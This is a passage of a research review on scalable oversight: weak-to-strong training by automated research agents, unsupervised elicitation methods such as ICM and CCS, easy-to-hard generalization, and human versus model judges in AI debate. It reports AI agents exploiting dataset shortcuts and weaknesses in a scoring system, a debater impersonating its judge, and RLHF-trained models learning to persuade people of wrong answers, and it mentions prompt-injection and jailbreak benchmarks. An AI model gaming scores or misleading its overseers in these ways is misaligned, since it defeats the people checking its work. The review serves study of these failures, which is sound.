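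The code shortcut was less obvious. The researchers had used several language models to write the programs so that no single model's style would dominate. An agent grouped the programs by the model that had probably written them, then found which groups contained more correct programs. The researchers had balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty to prevent a similar shortcut, but hadn't thought of this one. Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs, which is possible on a crisp task like this. Some agents exploited weaknesses in the scoring system. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks.

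Researchers often look for shortcuts with an out-of-distribution test, which uses examples from a different source or of a different difficulty. Wen and colleagues had built such tests into all three tasks, using AIME problems for mathematics and harder problems from the same collection for code. But the methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and code data also scored well on these tests.

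This probably happened because the new examples differed in difficulty but not in how the researchers had assembled them. If the models that wrote the solutions can usually solve an AIME problem, their most common answer is still usually right. Programs by different models may also keep their recognisable styles on harder problems. An out-of-distribution test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on the new data.

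The majority rule would fail on problems where the models share a misconception, as voting did on a few moves in Checkers Jumping. Shared mistakes are the main concern on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so a method that had learned, undetected, to follow the majority would do very well in the test and then fail on fuzzy tasks where the models make the same mistake.

Testing a method on a different kind of task is a better check. Two chat replies have no most common final answer, so a method found on chat preferences can't have learned to rely on one. This makes the best method's score of 0.94 on mathematics more convincing than the same score from an agent that had worked on mathematics from the start. But chat data may contain other shortcuts. If the labellers tended to prefer longer replies, for example, a method could exploit that, and the same tendency might well appear in other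 preference datasets.

Wen and colleagues say that none of them had predicted the agents' tricks. They could recognise the tricks afterwards because they knew what a legitimate solution would look like. With preferences, it is harder to tell whether a pattern is a shortcut or part of what people value. For example, people may prefer longer replies because they contain more useful information, or because length looks like effort.

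### Fuzzy content with an answer key

The chat task is fuzzy in content, since reasonable people can disagree about which of two replies is better, but the experiment scored it like a crisp task. Each pair had a recorded label that a prediction either matched or didn't, and every submission received a numerical score. Anthropic describes the agents' research problem as crisp because it has a verifiable outcome, and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

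A PGR of 0.97 therefore means that the student matched the recorded labels almost as well as a student trained on such labels. It doesn't mean that the student nearly always identified the better reply. If the labellers shared a bias towards confident replies, the student trained on their labels, which sets the ceiling, would learn that bias. A method that correctly identified the better replies could then score lower than one that learned the bias.

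The agents also depended on the labels, though they never received them directly. Each PGR they saw gave them a little information about the correct answers, and over hundreds of hours they used these scores to decide what to try next. Burns and colleagues had done something similar on a smaller scale during development. On a task without labels, the agents would have had no score to improve.

Anthropic hopes to get around this by using labelled tasks only to find the methods. If agents discovered a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train models to evaluate fuzzier work, such as planning a research project. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the method also working on tasks where nobody can calculate PGR to check. PGR fell from 0.97 to 0.47 between two tasks with answer keys, which is a reason to want much more evidence before relying on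 such a method.

### Searching on several benchmarks at once

Wen and colleagues recommended giving agents several datasets during the search and then testing the agents' methods on entirely new ones. An August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this on a different problem. Agents trained models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and following malicious instructions hidden in documents (prompt injection). A method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

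When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks meant to measure the same failure, which the agents hadn't seen, the method closed −11.9% and 2.0%. The pattern was the same for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

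In the main experiments, agents had to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once, and a method scored zero unless it improved all of them. The top method for each of the ten failures also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen. The methods the team selected for further testing kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Using several benchmarks seems to have helped, although the comparison covers only two of the ten failures.

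The team also compared benchmark scores with results from Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another to provoke bad behaviour. Petri rates the behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For deception, a method near the bottom of the agents' ranking received 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. So the benchmarks distinguished poor methods from decent ones but gave little indication of which decent method was best. Chen and colleagues present this pattern only as a question, and they tested just four methods for each of the two failures.

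They had more success with a production-grade model than the earlier team did. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. With the best solution, the model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent found that solution by trying more than 50 on the Opus checkpoint itself, whereas EM Posterior came from a search on small models.

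That may be the most practical way to avoid the problem of transfer between models, but it isn't a test of weak-to-strong training. The agent could measure its progress with an audit after each attempt, so it didn't have to rely on a weak supervisor's mistaken labels. The 65% also came from the same audit the agent was trying to score better on. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where agents would have no benchmark or audit to measure their progress.

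## Learning without reliable labels: adding realistic difficulties one at a time

Weak-to-strong training relies on flawed labels, but two other approaches use no human labels on the hard task. In easy-to-hard generalization, developers train a model on easy tasks that people can label correctly, then apply it to harder ones. In unsupervised elicitation, the model generates its own labels for the hard task, and an algorithm searches for the set of labels that fit together best, given what the model has already learned.

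Both approaches have done well on standard datasets. In 2026, a team altered such datasets to find out how much of this success depended on the datasets' design.

### Labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). Suppose a dataset contains the claims "3 + 4 = 7", "5 + 5 = 8" and "5 + 5 = 10", and ICM has to mark each one true or false without an answer key. The last two can't both be true. If ICM marks "5 + 5 = 8" as true and "5 + 5 = 10" as false, the labels follow no pattern the language model recognises. If it swaps them, all three labels agree with ordinary arithmetic, and the model can easily predict each one from the other two.

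ICM gives each set of labels a score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | all other labels) − number of contradictions

The constant α sets how much predictability counts toward the score. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search could score well by giving every claim the same label, which would be easy to predict but useless. ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then adds or changes one label at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, to reduce the chance of getting stuck.

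Models trained on ICM's labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They judged solutions to GSM8K problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. The fuzziest task, from the Alpaca dataset, was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. Models trained on ICM's labels reached 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for models trained on labels from individual people.

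The Alpaca result is encouraging, but the test answers were majority votes among four people, so it shows only that ICM's labels were a better guide than one person's labels to what a group of people would say.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tried a task that people do badly, identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the model reached about 80% with either ICM's labels or correct ones. This task is closer to the situation oversight methods are meant for.

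The results on commercial models changed between versions of the paper. In the June 2025 version, which used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a reward model trained without human labels scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's production labels. The assistant trained with the first reward model won 60% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the second. In a later version, which used Claude Sonnet 4, the two assistants were about equal on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

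The method did better relative to human labels on the fuzzier tasks. The researchers suspect this is because Anthropic's human labels are better on crisp tasks. But a production reward model scored the chat replies, so a higher chat score means only that another model rated the replies higher.

### How much the datasets helped

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested much simpler methods on the same datasets. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt was alone enough to recover 53% to 93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones. The examples show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, even though random labels can't teach it which answers are right. On these datasets, that information was often most of what the model lacked.

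A method that reused the model's own predictions as examples and removed contradictions recovered 83% to 100% of the gap. These datasets are a weak test of ICM because a method doesn't need to be especially sophisticated to do very well on them.

The consistency rule for TruthfulQA also leaked some of the answers, because it treated two answers as consistent if they had the same label in the answer key. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all share a label. If the model confidently labels Rome wrong, the rule marks the other three wrong too. This weakens what would otherwise be good evidence that the method can resist popular misconceptions.

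The ceiling set by training on correct labels was also low, because the original experiments used only about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, it rose by roughly 10 percentage points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. When they ran its published code on 256 Alpaca examples, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, so they would have needed correct labels to know when to stop.

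### Three convenient properties

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that standard datasets often have three properties that real tasks may lack:

- **Truth is the most salient feature.** No other feature of the examples is more prominent to the model.
- **The training data are balanced.** Right and wrong examples are about equally common.
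- **Every question has a definite answer** that the model is able to give.

They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. For the first, they paired right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and attached a cue to one solution in each pair at random. In one version, they stated in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In the others, they added punctuation to the solution or changed its tense. They also used two collections of real text with competing features: political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, and news-site comments labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness.

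The experiments removed balance by varying the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. They also varied the share of safe sequences of computer commands, using 50%, 99% or 100%; the unsafe sequences downloaded and ran malware. To remove definite answers, they mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as the view that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty.

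The tested methods fall into two families. Prompting involves asking the model whether a claim is true and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. In bootstrapped prompting, the model's answers from one round become the examples in the next round's prompts. Probing involves looking for a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) that separates true claims from false ones.

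One unsupervised probe, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that gives confident, opposite scores to a claim followed by "Yes" and the same claim followed by "No". Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the differences between such pairs vary most. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested on everything else.

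Some results are given as AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random good example above a random bad one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Change to the data | Result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| A professor agrees with a random solution | Most methods lose more than 10 points of accuracy | – |
| Extra punctuation | Most stay within 5 points | – |
| Changed tense | Most stay within 2 points | – |
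| Political leaning competes with accuracy | Methods follow leaning when asked about accuracy | Combined PCA probes |
| Toxicity competes with sexual explicitness | Methods follow toxicity about as much or more when asked about explicitness | Bootstrapped prompting |
| Only wrong solutions in training | CCS and PCA do as well as before or better | – |
| Only right solutions in training | CCS and PCA do significantly worse | – |
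| 99% or 100% safe commands in training | AUROC no higher than 0.75 | Easy-to-hard probe on the larger model (0.87) |
| Political opinions mixed with mathematics | All methods are overconfident about opinions | None |

### Planted cues and natural ones

Extra punctuation is an easy cue to add, but it had little effect. If the team had tested only punctuation and tense, they could have concluded that these methods are robust to distractions. The professor's opinion hurt performance much more, and Canavan and colleagues suggest this is because it was more salient to the model.

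The political statements show the problem most clearly. Every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy when the prompt asked about leaning, as they should, but nearly all the methods' labels still matched leaning better when the prompt asked about accuracy. A developer who had tried only the prompt about leaning would have thought that the prompt determined what the method found.

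*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) had already proved that CCS can't distinguish truth from other features by consistency alone. If a claim is true, its negation is false. Likewise, a conservative who accepts a claim would usually reject its negation, so labels based on political views can be just as consistent as labels based on truth.

ICM adds mutual predictability, which should help if correct labels are easier to predict from one another than popular but wrong ones. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theory of when this works. They show that debate, bootstrapping and ICM all search, exactly or approximately, for the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest joint probability. Their accuracy guarantee is strongest when the model closely matches the process that produces the correct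 answers. A model trained only on the physics of 1880, for example, would probably assign the highest joint probability to answers that wrongly assume the aether exists.

The professor test is harsher than real life in one way, because its professor was right only half the time. Real professors are usually right about school mathematics, so following one is often sensible. Real data are more likely to contain a cue that works on most examples but fails on the hardest ones. Such a cue could reduce average accuracy less and still mislead the model on the questions that people can't check.

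### When almost every example is good

A developer looking for rare failures might have 99 safe examples for every dangerous one. This imbalance is likely to cause trouble for the probes because of a step before training, which subtracts the average activation for all claims followed by "Yes" and does the same for "No". The step removes the effect of the added word and is meant to leave the effect of truth.

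Suppose an activation is +1 when the added word is right and −1 when it is wrong. If half of the claims are true, the average activation for "Yes" is 0, and subtracting it changes nothing. If 99% are true, the average is 0.98, so true claims end up at +0.02 and false ones at −1.98. Truth then accounts for only about 4% as much variance as when half of the claims are true, and some other feature can easily dominate. If every claim is true, subtracting the average removes truth completely.

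CCS and PCA did at least as well on training data with only wrong solutions as on balanced data, which the team called surprising. The simple explanation of why imbalance hurts implies that this imbalance should be just as harmful, so the explanation is incomplete. Testing imbalance in only one direction would not have revealed this.

The command data are harder to interpret because they lacked two of the convenient properties at once. According to the team's summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, performance was already low when safe and malicious sequences were equally common, partly because features such as length stood out. Imbalance often lowered it further.

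It also contained a possible shortcut. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A method could have used this difference to look better than it was, much as the AI agents in the weak-to-strong study did when they grouped programs by author.

The easy-to-hard probe wasn't trained on the command data, so the balance of that data couldn't affect it. With Llama 3.1 70B, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 after learning only to compare numbers. With Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. The easy-to-hard probe was the best method on the 70B model, but a test on the 8B model alone would have given a poor impression of it.

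### Opinions scored like facts

On the mixture of mathematics and politics, a good method would give right solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the mathematics scores / variance of all scores

The second variance gives equal weight to mathematics and politics. Suppose right solutions score +1, wrong ones −1, and every opinion 0. The variance is 1 for the mathematics scores and 0.5 for all the scores together, so relative confidence is 100%. If the mathematics scores stay the same but liberal opinions score +1 and conservative ones −1, the overall variance is 1 and relative confidence is 50%.

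Every method that had no labels for the mixed data scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking all the liberal answers as correct. CCS mostly learned to tell mathematics from politics. A probe trained with labels, including a middle score for opinions, did well. The model's activations therefore contained the necessary information, but the other methods failed to find it.

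This test is the closest of the three to fuzzy work, since many questions about a research plan have no settled answer. But in a real research plan, the answerable and unanswerable parts would be mixed and would look alike. The team acknowledges that the sharp difference between school mathematics and political opinion is unrealistic and caused some of the failures.

### Combining methods

Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining the two approaches. Unsupervised methods can find several prominent features in the hard data, and easy labelled examples might show which of them is truth. They trained one probe on the CCS objective and the easy labels together. In other versions, they pooled 128 or 256 probes and weighted each one by how well it did on the easy data or by whether it agreed with the rest of the pool.

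These combinations sometimes helped. On the political statements, only the pooled PCA probes tracked accuracy rather than political leaning. But they failed on the news comments, and no method did reliably well on all three difficulties. Weighting probes by agreement, like any majority vote, fails if most of them track political leaning.

### What the altered datasets can establish

The design's main strength is that it can identify causes. The mathematics problems and solutions were the same with and without the professor's opinion, so the opinion must have caused the fall in accuracy. The two studies that trained debaters on mathematics differed in several ways at once, so comparing them does not identify a cause.

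The altered data are still artificial. The team chose the cues and proportions, and real work could contain difficulties they didn't think of, or combine all three that they studied. For example, they suggest rebalancing the training data with rough labels from a simple prompt, but point out that those labels could follow a misleading cue.

The models were also small by current standards and had to answer without written reasoning. A model that worked through the problem could probably ignore a mistaken professor on school mathematics. Reasoning might not help on questions the model can't settle, where the professor's opinion may be the best evidence it has. The team also tested bootstrapped prompting instead of fine-tuning or ICM itself, because it takes less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy.

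Some choices made the methods look better than they would in practice. The researchers picked the layer of the network where CCS worked best on ordinary GSM8K problems, and they used the answer key to decide which end of an unsupervised probe meant "true". The methods failed even with this help, which makes the negative results more convincing, at least for these models.

### Easy for whom?

The easy-to-hard probe made an extreme jump, from comparing numbers to detecting malware. Most research on easy-to-hard generalization stays within one subject, and its results conflict. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that the results conflict partly because studies used human ratings to decide which questions are hard.

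They instead collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and estimated difficulty from those. In the formula they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty is right half the time, and one whose ability is two units higher is right 88% of the time. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the other nine.

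Training usually helped most on groups similar in difficulty to the training data. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and models sometimes did worse than before training. Neither easy nor hard training data improved results across the whole range of difficulty. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of these groups were small, with about 130 GSM8K problems and 75 questions from a set of mystery stories. The models had also already been instruction-tuned, so they may have had little to gain from any group. The result for MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, is more informative because each group had about 1,200 questions, and the benefit faded with distance there too.

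Human difficulty ratings mostly had little to do with which questions were hard for models. The hardest group included a question for eight-year-olds about what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. Kordi and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust earlier studies that split questions by human ratings, because their "hard" questions may have included many that were easy for models.

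How hard a task is for people determines whether it can be used in training. If some of the excluded tasks are easy for the model, easy-to-hard training may work well on them. But a developer can't identify those tasks by counting models' correct answers, because that requires an answer key.

The training method matters as well. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used reinforcement learning on the MATH problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on levels 4 and 5 after training on levels 1 to 3 than after training on all five (29.0% against 24.9% on level 4). Training on a random sample of the same size did worse, so having less data can't explain the improvement. Including the hardest problems seems to have made training less effective for a small model.

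A change in a task's form may be a bigger obstacle than a change in its difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that most training methods carried over from small problems to larger ones of the same form. When the same procedures appeared in a different form, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although two-stage training produced significant transfer. Moving from mathematics problems to research plans changes both form and difficulty.

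Bowkis and colleagues doubt some people's expectation that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will carry over to fuzzy ones. They think training on similar fuzzy tasks, with human feedback or the model's own critiques, better explains how well agents do on fuzzy tasks today. If so, current performance on fuzzy tasks is poor evidence for easy-to-hard generalization and gives little reason to expect success on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human feedback is unreliable.

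## Human judges and model judges

People judged the early debates about stories, but most newer experiments use model judges. Model judges are cheap, and training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. Many developers still want methods that work for human overseers, so it matters whether people and models respond to the same help in the same way.

### People with an unreliable assistant

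Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment with a language-model assistant. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant's help and a different 100 without it. On the exam questions, the participants and the assistant each scored 57.2% alone, and participants with the assistant scored 75.4%. On the stories, participants scored 48.6% alone, the assistant scored 59.2% alone, and participants with the assistant scored 76.8%. When the researchers combined the four participants' assisted answers, giving confident answers more weight, the scores rose to 78.0% on the exam questions and 86.0% on the stories.

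These results might suggest that people caught the assistant's mistakes by questioning it carefully. Participants did describe such tactics, including asking for a quotation from the story that contained the answer. But the exam result has a simpler possible explanation. If people know 43% of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest, they score 57%. If they accept the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and it is right on 57% of those questions too, they score

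0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 75%

That is almost exactly the observed score, and it requires no skill at spotting mistakes. The same calculation gives 72% for the stories, so questioning the assistant may have helped more there.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) proposed this explanation after reanalysing the data. On the exam questions, participants took an average of 5.6 turns in conversations that led to wrong answers and 4.5 in those that led to right ones. On the stories, there was no such difference. This is only weak support for the explanation, because hard questions could cause both long conversations and wrong answers. If the explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as models come to know everything that the person knows.

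The experiment also left out much of what makes oversight difficult. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. They never had to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough to use. Even with this feedback, they were overconfident. Combined answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories.

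Participants also found the assistant less useful for the fuzziest questions in the study, which asked for interpretation, such as what a story's message was. The assistant tended to invent details or rely on weak clues.

### When people know the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and told them that the AI was right most of the time. When asked directly, the AI had answered three of the four correctly.

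People scored about 55% before talking to the AI and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. Half of the participants first read the AI's arguments for both sides, which made no significant difference overall. Reading the arguments helped when the AI's original answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues had found a similar pattern when they compared debate with open consultancy before model judges.

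In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The freelancers first read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in that answer on average, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group that could earn $15 for every correct answer. The researchers suspect that finding support for any claim in the answer made people more confident in its conclusion.

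Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also scored 73%.

Average scores were similar, but scores varied less among the people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Their standard deviation was 4 percentage points, compared with 12 among the ten people without AI. It would have been about 6 points if each of them had had an independent 74% chance of answering each question correctly, so they were probably making many of the same mistakes. The comparison group was tiny, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. Still, the pattern is worrying because a majority vote would not correct shared mistakes.

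### The same kind of debate before people and models

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared human and model judges directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that it paid for research into such flights and then concluded they weren't viable.

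Some judges chose a statement, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others had a consultancy instead of a debate and could ask questions during it. Nothing was hidden from the judges, but most of the human judges lacked the relevant facts.

In the main debate condition, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Model judges had mixed results. The table shows five that judged without instructions about what to believe. The last column gives p-values, which the researchers adjusted upwards for the number of tests they ran.

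| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (main debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 | 1.0 |
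| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 | .068 |

### How large was the human gain?

The study collected 507 human decisions, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only 92 of them. Debate seems to have helped the people who made those 92 decisions. They corrected 19 wrong answers and abandoned 4 right ones. If they had just guessed again, they would have corrected about seven wrong answers for every five right ones they abandoned.

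But they started with unusually low accuracy, and their final accuracy was not clearly better than chance (the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 68%). Another 232 people read debates in the same way before taking part in group discussions. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one condition and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither change was significant after adjustment. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

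The comparison with consultancy is less certain. Only 80 people took part in that condition, and they started ten points higher than the main debate group. The final scores differ by about 9 points, with a standard error of nearly 8, so chance could explain the difference.

After the debate, Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different statement on the same topic. These people scored 58.4%, almost the same as those who answered the original question. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over to related questions. It may have, but this score wasn't significantly better than chance either.

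### Do models really respond differently?

The models started with much higher scores, probably because their training data had covered many of the facts. A judge that starts at 85% has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to lose. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 10.5% of its right answers, which is the same share as people did. It corrected 18% of its wrong answers, compared with 35% for people. If a group of people had started at 85% and changed their answers at the human rates, they would have ended at

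0.85 × 0.895 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 81%

Debate would then have made the human judges less accurate. This shows that much of the difference between people and Claude could come from their starting points. It isn't a prediction, since people who know an answer are presumably harder to sway than people who guessed it.

The evidence for GPT-5.2's improvement and for Claude's decline is about equally strong. GPT-5.2 changed 13 answers for the better and 2 for the worse, while Claude changed 5 for the better and 17 for the worse. Only GPT-5.2's p-value is below .05, but that is not a good reason to accept its improvement and dismiss Claude's decline.

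The researchers tried to give models a more human starting point. They told half of them to hold a false belief about the topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the other half to hold a true one. Average accuracy before the debate fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Both gains were significant and close to the pooled human gain. The other three models' accuracy hardly changed.

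This makes the title's claim about weaker models look too broad. But an assigned belief is a poor substitute for a real one. Each model had to answer from its assigned point of view but also revise that view if the debate gave strong reasons to, so the results may partly reflect how it reconciled those two instructions.

Three smaller models, with four to eight billion parameters, all became less accurate after debate, although only Gemma's decline, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. These models strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second, so testing only one order would have led to the wrong conclusion about debate.

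### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model can be a poor substitute for human judges even when it is as accurate as they are. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested models on the same debates that people had judged. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, but they gave the same verdict in only 67.9% of cases. Two judges with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree 58% of the time, so GPT-4o shared some of people's mistakes, but far from all of them.

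The team also gave GPT-4o personas that matched individual participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5%, and it agreed with the people it was imitating 66.1% of the time. If its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, they would have agreed about 61% of the time. So the personas made the model's verdicts more accurate but didn't make it judge debates more like those people, which means they wouldn't help a developer who wants to know how people would react.

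The ranking of methods also differed between the two studies. Debate beat consultancy on COVID-19 claims for every kind of judge, and by 19 points with a small Qwen model as the judge. Debate had no clear advantage over consultancy on Carro and colleagues' statements when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. Both studies used factual claims with known answers, so fuzziness can't explain the difference.

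Human and model judges can also have different weaknesses. In the mathematics study by Kenton and colleagues, a proposer won approval by adding text that impersonated the judge. A person would probably have noticed it immediately, but might have been fooled by something the model would have caught.

### Mistakes that training can exploit

Suppose a rater approves 20% of wrong answers. If these approvals are random, a model can't write a wrong answer that is more likely to be approved than any other. Right answers will earn more reward on average, so training will still favour them.

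But perhaps the rater approves wrong answers whenever they cite an impressive source, and 20% of wrong answers do. The error rate is the same at first, but the model can learn to cite an impressive source every time, and the rater will then approve all of its wrong answers. Collecting more ratings would only teach the model to do this more reliably.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a similar effect in people. Participants had 3 to 10 minutes to check a model's answers to questions about QuALITY stories and to programming problems. After ordinary RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs.

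If people had approved wrong answers purely at random, they would not have started approving them more often. The model must therefore have learned to produce wrong answers that people find convincing, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. A technique for detecting deliberately planted deception failed to detect this kind. The time limits were short, and people might have caught more mistakes with longer to check, but the freelancers who had 20 minutes and a search engine still became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers.

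A larger panel of judges may not prevent this. When Carro and colleagues enlarged panels of Claude Sonnet 4 from three judges to seven, accuracy did not improve significantly. When most judges on a panel had been told to hold the false belief, the panel usually voted for it. Discussing the debate raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of identical models. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it's unclear which kind of variety helped.

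Among human judges, combining separate judgements gave the best results. The researchers formed groups of three from people who had read the same debate and weighted their votes by confidence. These groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Discussion left people's accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after) but made them more confident. None of these groups faced debaters trained against them, so the results don't show whether voting would protect people from mistakes that a model had learned to exploit.

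### How close these tasks are to fuzzy ones

An earlier study by Carro and others, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions to measure how persuasive debaters were when they argued for or against their own prior beliefs. Carro and colleagues point out that a subjective question can show whether a debate changes someone's mind, but not whether it improves their judgement.

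The 2025 study also found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns, but the small models in the 2026 study favoured the first of two arguments written at the same time. Researchers can test for such bias on any fuzzy task, without knowing the right answer, by swapping the order and seeing whether the verdict changes. A judge that passes could still be wrong in both orders.

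The COVID-19 claims are closer to fuzzy work in one respect, because people had real beliefs about them. The participants were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group but only 4.7 for the sceptics, which could be chance (p = 0.2). About half of the advantage in the mainstream group arose because consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%. When a consultant argued against people who had started with the right answer, fewer than half kept it.

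But this was a weak test of whether debate can overcome a shared misconception. Before the debates, the sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and the mainstream group 64.2%, so their differing beliefs had little effect on how many of these claims they got wrong. Experts had also checked every claim against scientific papers, so the task had fairly clear answers.

Recchia and colleagues' second study resembles real oversight most closely in its working conditions, although its questions had only two possible answers. People checked a long answer on a subject they didn't know, and they knew what the AI had concluded. The researchers warn that the same bias could arise even if overseers aren't shown the AI's answer, because they may be able to guess it. Their example is a person deciding whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to be aligned. That person would know the model's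 answer and might trust it because the model was usually right about other things.

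## What the cases have in common and what a testbed needs

For each kind of experiment, the table below shows what carried over from an artificial setting to a more natural one: whether a method helped (direction), how much it helped (size), which method or version did best (ranking) and how methods failed. A "yes" in the last column would mean that the artificial setting had already revealed the problems found in the more natural one.

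| Method | Artificial setting | More natural setting | Direction | Size | Ranking | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Algorithmic puzzles | Summaries of novels | Not tested | No | Not tested | No |
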